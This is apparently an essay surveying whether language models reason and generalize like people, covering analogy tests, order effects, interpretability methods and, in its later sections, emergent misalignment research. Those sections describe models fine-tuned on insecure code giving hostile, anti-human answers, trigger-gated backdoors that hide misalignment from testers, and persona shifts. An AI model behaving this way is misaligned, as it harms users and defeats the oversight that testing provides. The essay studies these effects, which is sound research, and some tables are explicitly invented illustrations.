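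Lewis and Mitchell point out that, as well as counting, running code turned *b f z t* → *b f z n* into 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, a familiar kind of number pattern. Webb and colleagues accept this, but reply that people also solve strange problems by recasting them in familiar terms. To find out whether the counting or the conversion to numbers mattered, a researcher could give a model without code a list of the letters one and two places away from each letter. This would remove the need to count without turning the letters into numbers.

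Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. They used nine-cell grids in which the solver infers a pattern from the digits and fills in the missing cell. They either moved the missing cell from its usual bottom-right position or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original | Missing cell moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
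| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4's method evidently depended on where the gap was but not on the digits. In a separate check, GPT-4 found the gap in all nine positions, so it had not just misunderstood the layout. If Lewis and Mitchell had only replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 would have looked as robust as people. Each alteration tests only the part of the process it affects, so it is worth trying several.

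After Webb and colleagues' reply, the success claim is still reasonably well supported, at least for GPT-4 combined with code. The reply doesn't support the process claim, and Webb and colleagues say that people do not need to write code to count a list.

### Newer models on the scrambled alphabet

The best recent models no longer fail on these problems. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 problems in the same scrambled alphabet. The table also includes Webb and colleagues' available results for people and for GPT-4 with code.

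| Solver | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 with code (2024 preprint) | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 used its high reasoning setting, but at the low setting it still solved 89 percent of the problems with one-letter steps. The collapse that Hodel and West found in GPT-3 is therefore not a general property of language models. But GPT-5.4 doesn't match people either, since it solves nearly twice as many problems with two-letter steps as they do.

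Long and colleagues used one alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so it may be in newer models' training data. Using a new alphabet for each problem would remove this doubt. Webb and colleagues tried a second alphabet with GPT-4 and code and got nearly identical results.

Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so their scoring may also miss some good reasoning. Several models did very badly at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. With two-letter steps, Qwen solved 3 percent of these problems and GLM 7 percent. In Webb and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 with code got all ten problems of this kind wrong, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. Some of Qwen's and GLM's wrong answers may also follow valid rules. Classifying them, as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC, would show how many do.

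### Order effects with exact and limited learners

An altered problem is more useful for testing the process claim when people's answers change too, because a model then has to change in the same way, not just stay accurate. The order of examples in the number game is a good choice. Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman studied it in *Online learning of symbolic concepts* (2017), using two sequences with the same seven numbers:

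- **31 early:** 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- **31 late:** 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

Every number except 31 is a multiple of three. People tend to settle on numbers around 30 in the first case and on multiples of three in the second. This is a form of anchoring, in which an early impression keeps influencing people's judgment after the evidence contradicts it.

An exact Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion from both sequences. For two rules, we can write Bayes' rule as

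final odds = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₇

where each *r* is the probability of one example under the first rule divided by its probability under the second. A product is the same in any order. This assumes that the learner treats the examples as exchangeable, which means that each rule gives a list the same probability however its numbers are arranged.

For example, suppose the only candidates are "numbers from 20 to 40", which accepts 21 numbers, and "multiples of three from 20 to 40", which accepts 7. The learner gives them equal priors and assumes that one example in a hundred is a mistake, which could be any number from 1 to 100. Each multiple of three in that range is then about three times as likely under the multiples rule. The number 31 is about 470 times as likely under the range rule, because under the multiples rule it could only be a mistake.

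| Numbers seen | Odds with 31 early | Odds with 31 late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 for multiples | 3 to 1 for multiples |
| 2 | 158 to 1 for the range | 9 to 1 for multiples |
| 5 | 5.9 to 1 for the range | 241 to 1 for multiples |
| 6 | 2 to 1 for the range | 2 to 1 for the range |
| 7 | 1.5 to 1 for multiples | 1.5 to 1 for multiples |

The exact learner's odds differ greatly between the two orders at first, but they are identical from the sixth number on, once it has seen the same numbers in both. It also ends up uncertain which rule is right, whereas people tend to commit to one.

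A learner with limited memory can't always recover in this way. When 31 comes late, the range rule has a probability of only about 0.4 percent after five numbers. If the learner keeps 20 hypotheses at that point, drawn at random in proportion to their probability, there is a 92 percent chance that all 20 are the multiples rule. If they are, the learner has to treat 31 as a mistake or think of the range rule again. With 70 hypotheses, the chance of losing the range rule falls to 75 percent. This is why reducing the number of hypotheses strengthened anchoring in the learner that Piriyakulkij and colleagues built.

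Having people remember three extra numbers strengthened their preference for multiples of three when 31 came late. It made almost no difference when 31 came early, perhaps because most people had already settled firmly on numbers around 30.

The memory task matters because order effects can have causes other than limited memory. A learner who thinks that a helpful teacher starts with the most typical examples, or that the rule can change partway through, would not treat the examples as exchangeable, so even exact Bayesian updating could depend on order. But remembering three extra numbers should not change what someone believes about the teacher, so the stronger effect suggests that limited memory is a cause.

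The effect also occurs in tasks that aren't about numbers. In *Algorithms of Adaptation in Inductive Inference* (2022), people ran small experiments to find a hidden rule, made a guess, and revised it after seeing more evidence. Their revised guesses kept idiosyncratic parts of the earlier ones.

### Testing whether a model anchors

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared people with their Bayesian learner on these sequences, but not with GPT-4 on its own. A researcher could easily test a language model directly by asking it, after the seventh number, whether 32 and 60 belong. A model that has settled on multiples of three should accept 60 and reject 32, and one that has settled on numbers around 30 should do the opposite.

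The published sequences may be in the training data, so the researcher should write thirty or more new sets with the same structure. One set might contain six multiples of four (40, 44, 32, 28, 48 and 52) and one exception (41). Human participants should get the new sets too.

A model might also react to the order for reasons that have nothing to do with anchoring on a rule. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, GPT-4 chose which of two stories was analogous to a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second, while people scored 78 percent either way. Several controls would help to detect this kind of sensitivity to position:

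- **Shuffle the multiples.** Leave 31 in place and rearrange the other six numbers. They fit both rules equally well, so a large change in the answers would suggest that the model is reacting to particular numbers in particular places.
- **Ask about the exception.** In a separate prompt, ask how many of the seven numbers are not multiples of three. If the model often misses a late 31, its order effect may come from overlooking the number.
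- **Move the whole list.** Put unrelated text before or after the seven numbers. Their order stays the same, but their distance from the question changes.
- **Vary the answer options.** Put "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half.

It also matters whether the model answers after every number, as people do, or only at the end. If it answers after every number, its earlier answers stay in the prompt, and its later ones may just be consistent with them. To check, the researcher can replace the earlier answers with another learner's and see whether the model follows them just as closely.

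The memory task is the hardest part to reproduce with a model. A person has to rehearse three numbers, but a model can look back at them in its prompt, so the same instruction may not burden it. A researcher could instead show the model one number at a time, delete the earlier ones, and let it carry forward a note with only a few candidate rules. If the model then showed anchoring, the cause would be the memory limit the researcher imposed, so the result would not show that the model ordinarily has such a limit.

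The results in the next table are invented. The percentages are the share of cases in which the learner settles on the multiples rule.

| Learner (invented data) | 31 early | 31 late | 31 late, with memory task | Overlooks a late 31 in the control? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 65% | 80% | No | |
| Model A | 28% | 62% | 77% | No | Anchors as people do, which supports a similar limit on the rules it considers |
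| Model B | 45% | 46% | 45% | No | Does not anchor, which counts against the process claim |
| Model C | 28% | 62% | 62% | Yes | Probably has a general bias about position |
| Model D | 28% | 62% | 63% | No | Anchors, but the memory task may not have burdened it |

Models A, C and D would fit people equally well in an experiment that varied only the order of the examples. Model A's result would be the best evidence of a shared process, because Model A matches people on two changes and passes the control. That result would still not show which part of the network is responsible. Model A might be considering only a few rules, or it might give late examples less weight when it has more to do.

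### Probing, patching and ablation

At each layer, a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record and change these numbers, and three methods for doing so are common.

**Probing** tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher records the activations for many prompts and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict that information from them, such as whether the examples follow the multiples rule or the range rule. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. A probe may also pick up something correlated with the rule, such as how many odd numbers are in the list, so the test prompts should break such correlations.

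**Activation patching** tests whether the network uses information about a pattern in its prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the examples *lamp river lamp* and *coat seven coat*, followed by *glass moon*. The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be *glass*. A second prompt also ends with *glass moon*, but its examples have the pattern ABB, such as *lamp river river*, so the next word should be *moon*. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations at one place in the network, then runs the second prompt and replaces the activations at that place with the saved ones. If the answer changes from *moon* to *glass*, that place carries information about the pattern, and the rest of the network acts on it.

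The change is usually partial, so it helps to measure it. Suppose *glass* has a probability of 90 percent after the first prompt and 10 percent after the second. If patching raises the second figure to 70 percent, it has restored 60 of the 80 points, or 75 percent. The researcher should also patch in activations from an unrelated prompt for comparison, since almost any disturbance can change an answer.

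**Ablation** tests whether a network depends on a particular part. The researcher switches the part off, for example by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output, and checks which abilities suffer. If the model can no longer continue ABA patterns but still completes ordinary sentences, the part probably has a special role in following patterns. If the model can no longer write at all, the experiment shows little about that role. An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the part was unused, because another part may compensate for its loss.

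Researchers can also apply these methods to the order effect. Both of Thaker and colleagues' sequences contain the same numbers and end in 39, so a researcher could copy activations from the run where 31 comes late into the run where it comes early. If the model then rejected 32 and accepted 60, the copied activations would contain something like its current choice of rule. Tracing that choice back to the fifth number would show whether the model had already settled on a rule before 31 appeared.

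### Evidence of symbols inside language models

When Webb and colleagues defended GPT-4's ability to reason by analogy, they added that a full account would have to examine the mechanisms inside the network. Taylor Webb is also a coauthor of a study that does this. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at how models continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. They describe three stages, carried out by attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text:

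1. In the early layers, some heads replace each word with an abstract variable, such as A or B, according to whether it repeats another word.
2. In the middle layers, other heads find the pattern in these variables and predict which variable comes next.
3. In the later layers, a last group of heads looks up the word that the predicted variable stands for and produces it.

In the example above, the heads in the middle layers would predict A, and those in the later layers would retrieve *glass*, the word A now stands for. This procedure works for words that have never appeared together, which is what a solver needs when the researcher changes the alphabet. It is therefore good evidence that models can do more than continue text that resembles their training data. But the patterns are very simple. A learner in the number game also has to come up with candidate rules and compare them, and heads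 that track repetition don't explain how a model would do that.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a broader method, DISCOVER, which looks for a symbolic description that closely approximates a network's activations. The descriptions build on tensor product representations, an older way of storing a structure as a sum of parts, each combining an item with its role. For example, the list 4, 7, 9 becomes "4 in first place" plus "7 in second place" plus "9 in third place", with each part written as a vector of numbers. The running example is a small network that reverses lists, and later experiments cover language models doing arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks.

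Researchers can test such a description by changing the network's activations. If they subtract "7 in second place" and add "2 in second place", the network should behave as if it had read 4, 2, 9. In the study, similar interventions changed the behavior of language models. This is stronger evidence than a close fit alone, because a description could fit the activations well and still leave out whatever the network acts on.

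In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), the Yale linguist Tom McCoy compares the symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots up close and a picture from a distance. In Marr's terms, individual activations belong to the implementation level, and the symbols describe the same system at the algorithmic level.

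### Would a similar mechanism make a model human-like?

A symbolic mechanism would remove one common objection to the process claim, that a neural network has nothing like the variables and rules that many theories attribute to human thought. But a computer program that reverses a list also uses variables, and that doesn't make it a model of human induction. Yang and colleagues' three stages may simply be an efficient way to continue an ABA pattern, one that any system trained on enough text might learn.

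We also lack comparable evidence from people. Nobody can patch activations in a person's brain, and psychologists still disagree about whether people use symbols when they infer a rule. Brain imaging can compare how people and models organize information, but it can't easily show how they compute an answer. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study which suggests that people and models organize the meaning of a sentence quite differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". That result concerns language, not induction, but it is a reason not to assume that a symbolic structure found in a model is the one people use.

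Different internals would not refute the process claim either, if the differences were only at the implementation level. Attention heads and neurons could carry out the same steps, just as the gears in one of Marr's cash registers and the chips in the other do. Differences in the steps themselves would matter. If a model weighed every candidate rule at once and kept them all, while people keep a few and drop the rest, the two would have different algorithms even if both used symbols.

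The most convincing evidence would show that changing a mechanism inside a model has the same effect as a comparable change has on people. Suppose researchers found the part of an open model that holds its candidate rules. They could reduce the number of rules it can hold and present the sequences again. If anchoring grew stronger when 31 came late and stayed about the same when it came early, the model would be responding to a smaller memory as people respond to the distractor task. The same intervention should not change the model's answers on problems with only one plausible rule. These results would support a specific claim about how that model handles competing rules, but the claim would not necessarily apply to other models. For systems such as GPT-5.4, whose weights are not public, outside researchers would have to rely on altered problems.

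## Using human-likeness to predict how a model will generalize

Most people who rely on a language model decide what else to trust it with from the answers they have seen, not by patching its activations or testing it on a shuffled alphabet. If those answers look like a person's, they tend to expect the model to handle new cases as a person would. This expectation applies the generalization claim in practice, and it is itself an induction from a few answers to all the unseen ones.

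### What the inference assumes

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model answered the tested cases as people do.
2. It had not learned those answers, or answers to nearly identical cases, in training.
3. Cases that people treat as alike are also alike for the model.
4. Nobody has changed the model since the test.
5. Therefore the model will answer new cases as people would.

According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers who expect a simulation of human behavior to carry over to new scenarios usually assume, but seldom check, that the model has seen neither the old scenarios nor the new ones. The paper cites a count in which only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on scenarios that were new to the models.

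The assumption that people and models see the same cases as similar is harder to test and sometimes wrong. On ConceptARC, o3's unintended rules fitted every example but often produced the wrong grid for the next case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) slightly changed the wording of moral scenarios and concluded that similar wording predicted the models' answers better than similar meaning did. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for grammar. People could extend a pattern from its form alone, while models that succeeded on new cases seemed to rely on similar meaning. The tasks were very different, so both results may be right. In each study, the model grouped cases differently from people, and a tester who had seen only the familiar cases might not have noticed.

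### What people expect after seeing one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing one of a language model's answers changes what people expect of it. They asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to keeping track of players on a soccer field. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer changed nobody's prediction, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would. They collected 18,972 judgments in total.

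BERT predicted fairly well when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color barely raised people's confidence in a hard chemistry answer, but a wrong one would have lowered it. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who fails the easy question will probably fail the hard one.

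The same habits misled people about Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It also tracked the players in one soccer problem but lost track of them in another with almost the same wording. People who saw the right answer in each pair became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well their successes matched people's expectations, which they estimated with BERT. Wrong answers count more when the user is more cautious. For someone who uses a model only when at least 99 percent sure it will be right, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The table shows four of the models, and higher scores are better.

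| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight for the less cautious user and the worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the differences in the last column are tiny. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score there is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. People would have given those questions a little over a 60 percent chance of a right answer whichever model they were judging, so small models gave them about as much false confidence as large ones.

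Later work has looked at choices as well as right answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made economic decisions and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. This is the clearest evidence that people use human-likeness to predict models, although doing so misled them in this experiment.

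People also expect an AI system that does well at one task to do well at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Raux and Dreyfuss in which an error on an easy task lowered people's estimate of an AI system more than an error on a hard one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace such habits to how useful it is to attribute minds to other people. Until recently, only people could hold a long and sensible conversation, so people tend to attribute minds to AI systems that use language fluently.

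Models' abilities are less closely related than people expect when they generalize this way. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* found that models with high benchmark scores, including reasoning models, often failed on variations of simple problems, though the models it tested are no longer current. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models predicted facts about individuals from a data set, and their success on some facts often did not carry over to another fact in the same data. Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalize about models differently as they gained experience with them, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

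### Emergent misalignment and the bird names

Developers who fine-tune a model face the same problem with more at stake. Their examples can cover only a few of the situations the model will encounter, so they have to guess how it will generalize to the rest. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, some of which expressed anti-human views. According to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, though nothing in the training data expressed anti-human views.

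Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. According to the technology news site The Decoder, these models became strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but behaved normally otherwise, so testing them without it would not have revealed the problem.

A second paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), showed that the training data need not be harmful or even unpleasant. Betley and a partly different team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

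Other groups have since produced broad misalignment from many kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, used statements of unusual but harmless tastes. The table gives the share of answers counted as misaligned.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Source |
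|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | about 20% | Kowatek |
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad financial advice | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad sports advice | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Unusual artistic tastes | 5.9% | *Position* |
| Scatological tastes | 4.5% | *Position* |

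*Position* compares its figures with another group's rate of 4.0 percent after training on misaligned code. That is a fifth of the rate for GPT-4o, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that a single rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions, and that some evaluations count lost ability as changed behavior. Two models with the same rate can also misbehave in quite different ways.

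*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a rival reading of the original result, in which training on insecure code damaged the restraint the model had learned in earlier training but didn't give it bad intentions. When GPT-4o judged whether a person or a language model had written various answers, it was far more likely to attribute the insecure-code model's answers to a person. If this reading is right, the harmless tastes are less puzzling, because any training that pulls a model away from a standard assistant's answers might let some unpleasant ones through.

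### Would a person infer the same thing?

The prediction depends on which person we compare the model to. Someone who read thousands of exchanges in which a programmer asked for help and got sabotaged code might well conclude that whoever wrote the code was malicious, and expect them to lie about other things. But a programmer whose employer trained them to write such code would not usually become hostile to humanity.

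The bird names show the difference between reading examples and learning from them even more clearly. A reader who saw only the outdated names might guess that they came from a 19th-century author, who would know nothing about airplanes. A student who memorized the names would still think like a person living today. In both experiments, the model behaved like the author a reader would imagine. The prediction that a model will generalize as a person would is therefore too vague unless it specifies whether the person is reading the examples or learning from them.

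*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, found a similar effect without any fine-tuning. They put harmless facts about Hitler's life in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. After 5 to 10 facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change was sudden, with the halfway point at about six facts, and it fitted a statistical model in which each fact adds evidence for one identity over another. A human reader could also identify Hitler from a few such facts, but would not adopt his opinions.

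Neither the reader nor the trainee helps predict the effect of training on unusual tastes. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained models on answers expressing such tastes, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some misaligned behavior. Answers expressing popular tastes produced none. Most people would find this musical taste odd, but probably few would infer malice from it.

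These are guesses about what people would infer, made by someone who already knows the results. Forecasts collected in advance would be much better evidence. The Decoder reports that Betley and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers before publication and asked how surprising they found various results. But Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) places the survey before the experiments and reports that the experts failed to predict the outcome. If respondents already knew the results they were rating, hindsight could have affected their ratings. Even forecasts made before the experiments would show what safety researchers expect of models, not what ordinary people would infer from the same examples. There seems to have been no survey about the bird names.

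### Changing the stated reason

People draw different conclusions from the same behavior when they learn the reason for it. Someone who hears a woman speak only Spanish may assume she always does, but not if they know her teacher has just told her to. If models infer character from their training examples in a similar way, giving an innocent reason for the behavior in those examples should limit what they learn from it.

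Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused much less misalignment when the user asked for the code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. In each training example, they include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. They then train as usual and test the model without the instruction.

In the simplest experiment, a model trained on answers to math problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters, learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training data was insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the hostile answers, but the model still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking instruction with no mention of the flaw had no such effect,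 so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining away. Let *y* be the training answer, *x* the question, and *s* the added instruction. The instruction accounts for

log P(*y* | *x*, *s*) − log P(*y* | *x*)

where both probabilities come from the model before fine-tuning. Suppose it gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 percent ordinarily and 90 percent after the instruction. Without the instruction, training has to make up the gap between 1 percent and certainty, which is 4.6 on the natural log scale. The instruction accounts for 4.5 of this, so only 0.1 is left to change the model's general habits.

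This is good evidence that models take account of reasons, but they don't seem to do so in a very human way. Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning "malice" worked better than ones that mentioned only being "evil", a distinction few people would think important. They also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to write in capitals. The instruction about malice also reduced misalignment from training on the unusual tastes, even though that data contained no malice for a person to explain away.

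### The case for starting from people

Models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this probably gives them many human-like concepts, including helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, before developers train them as assistants. Carlsmith thinks that having these concepts so early makes them more likely to shape a model's motives, though a model can know a concept without acting on it. He also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

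Carlsmith is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that current methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives. He complains that people worried about alignment count each case of bizarre behavior as evidence but ignore the many cases in which models generalize well. The complaint applies to this literature too. The bird-name result became famous because it was surprising, and researchers rarely write papers about models that learn cooking advice and go on behaving normally.

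He considers it quite plausible that models' motives are alien, and accepts that this would make their behavior in new situations harder for people to predict. His main argument is that safety may not require human-likeness. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make and are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, a model with strange motives could be safe if it refused to act against its instructions in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Developers would still have to predict those refusals, using a method that works whether or not the model resembles a person.

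### The case for training statistics and simplicity

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, proposes working out how a language model will behave from what it was trained to do, which is to predict the next word. It predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. Imagining a careful person doing these tasks would not lead to that prediction. Experiments confirmed it on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers.

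The effect has persisted through some changes in training. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 still did better on examples with probable answers and wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable. More reasoning can nearly eliminate related errors on easy tasks. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with 80.3 percent accuracy without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of reasoning. The improvement came on made-up words, which the models could not have memorized.

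Training statistics may also explain the bird names. In a comment on the experiment, Olli Saarikivi notes that GPT-4.1's training data must have included many texts by 19th-century speakers and probably none by people who adopt a 19th-century voice only when naming birds. Both hypotheses fit the training examples equally well, so by Bayes' rule the 19th-century speaker is more probable because it has the higher prior. Saarikivi suggests mixing in modern answers on other subjects, which would contradict that hypothesis. The model might then use the 19th-century voice only for birds.

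Others point to a bias toward simple or stable solutions. Intelligibberish describes experiments in which a general tendency to misbehave fitted the training data better than a narrow one and was more robust to disturbances. On this account, a model becomes broadly misaligned because that is easier to learn than being misaligned about one subject.

People also prefer simple hypotheses, so we can't treat simplicity as an alternative to human-likeness until we say what counts as simple. "Use the old names for birds" is a simple rule for a student, but "this is a 19th-century speaker" may be simpler for a model trained on whole documents. Both could be following the same principle with different priors, like the two learners in the first section who disagreed about 32.

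Some predictors make no use of what the examples mean. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterward. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others. The two rates lay close to a line:

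Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 80 percent of medical questions should give unsafe answers to about 50 percent of home repair questions. If it gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions, the figure for home repair should be about 31 percent.

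When the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. These are good predictions, but they require the model's rate on the training subject, which nobody knows until training has begun.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe behavior generally spread less when they trained only the last three layers of a network than when they trained only the first three. For medicine and home repair, the slope was 0.37 with the last layers and 0.63 with the first. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference. The examples were the same whichever layers were trained, so a person would draw the same inference from them. Human-likeness therefore can't predict the difference between training the first layers and training the last.

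### Forecasts made before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone could predict such changes from the data. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on given data will clearly increase a given failure. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

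Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the failure increased and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25.

Leading language models did poorly when asked directly to predict failures. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 at ranking likely failures above unlikely ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.80. It had a language model rate how consistently and how broadly the training data encouraged misbehavior, then combined those ratings with how common each failure was in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it.

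This method's Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better). Always forecasting 50 percent would have scored 0.25, but 0.17 is a fairer baseline. Only about 22 percent of the test cases showed an increase, and a forecaster who knew this could have scored 0.17 by always giving 22 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four pieces of information, ranked the cases by risk almost as well as this method did, but its probability estimates were poor and it scored 0.206.

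Chen and colleagues compared only automated forecasters, so their results don't show whether human inference would have helped. They also measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. But the benchmark needs only a few additions to become a test of human-likeness.

1. **Write new data sets.** Published ones won't do, because panelists and language models may know the results. Most should be ordinary, and some should come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as the stated reason.
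2. **Fix the outcomes.** For each data set, choose subjects that the training examples don't cover. Define a broad change in advance, for example as a rise of 10 percentage points over the same model trained on matched ordinary data.
3. **Question the human panel.** Show people a sample of the examples. Ask one group what the author would probably say on the new subjects, another what a person trained to give these answers would say, and a third what the model will do.
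4. **Record rival forecasts.** These should include the rate of change in earlier experiments, Chen and colleagues' method, and a text-based predictor. The last could put the examples in the untrained model's prompt, as Berczi and colleagues did, and record its answers to the new questions.
5. **Train several times.** *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* found that networks of the type behind language models learned different rules from the same ambiguous data, depending on the settings and on random variation between runs. Score each forecast against every run and average the results.

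In the next table, the outcomes roughly follow the published experiments, but the forecasts are invented. The panel is the group that imagines a person trained on the examples.

| Training data | Broad change? | Panel | Squared error | Text-based predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, no reason given | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Insecure code for teaching | No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
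| Outdated bird names | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Unpopular tastes | Yes | 5% | 0.90 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Popular tastes | No | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.34** | | **0.13** |

Three of the five cases are famous surprises, so we can't reject human-likeness as a predictor just because the panel does worse than someone who always gives 50 percent. Suppose we add ten ordinary data sets that cause no broad change, and the panel and the text-based predictor both give each a 5 percent chance of causing one. The panel's score improves to 0.12 and the text-based predictor's to 0.05. A forecaster who always gives 20 percent, the true rate in this larger set, scores 0.16. The panel now beats that forecaster, although its judgment of the hard cases is as bad as before. The mixture of data sets should therefore resemble what developers use, and researchers should report the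 surprising cases separately.

Forecasts for pairs of training runs are more informative than the overall score. Some pairs use the same examples with and without an innocent reason for the behavior. If the reason prevents a broad change, a forecaster who understands reasons will give the two versions different probabilities. Other pairs train different layers on the same examples. If the behavior spreads in only one of those runs, a forecaster who looks only at the examples must still give both the same probability, so their average Brier score on the pair can't be better than 0.25.

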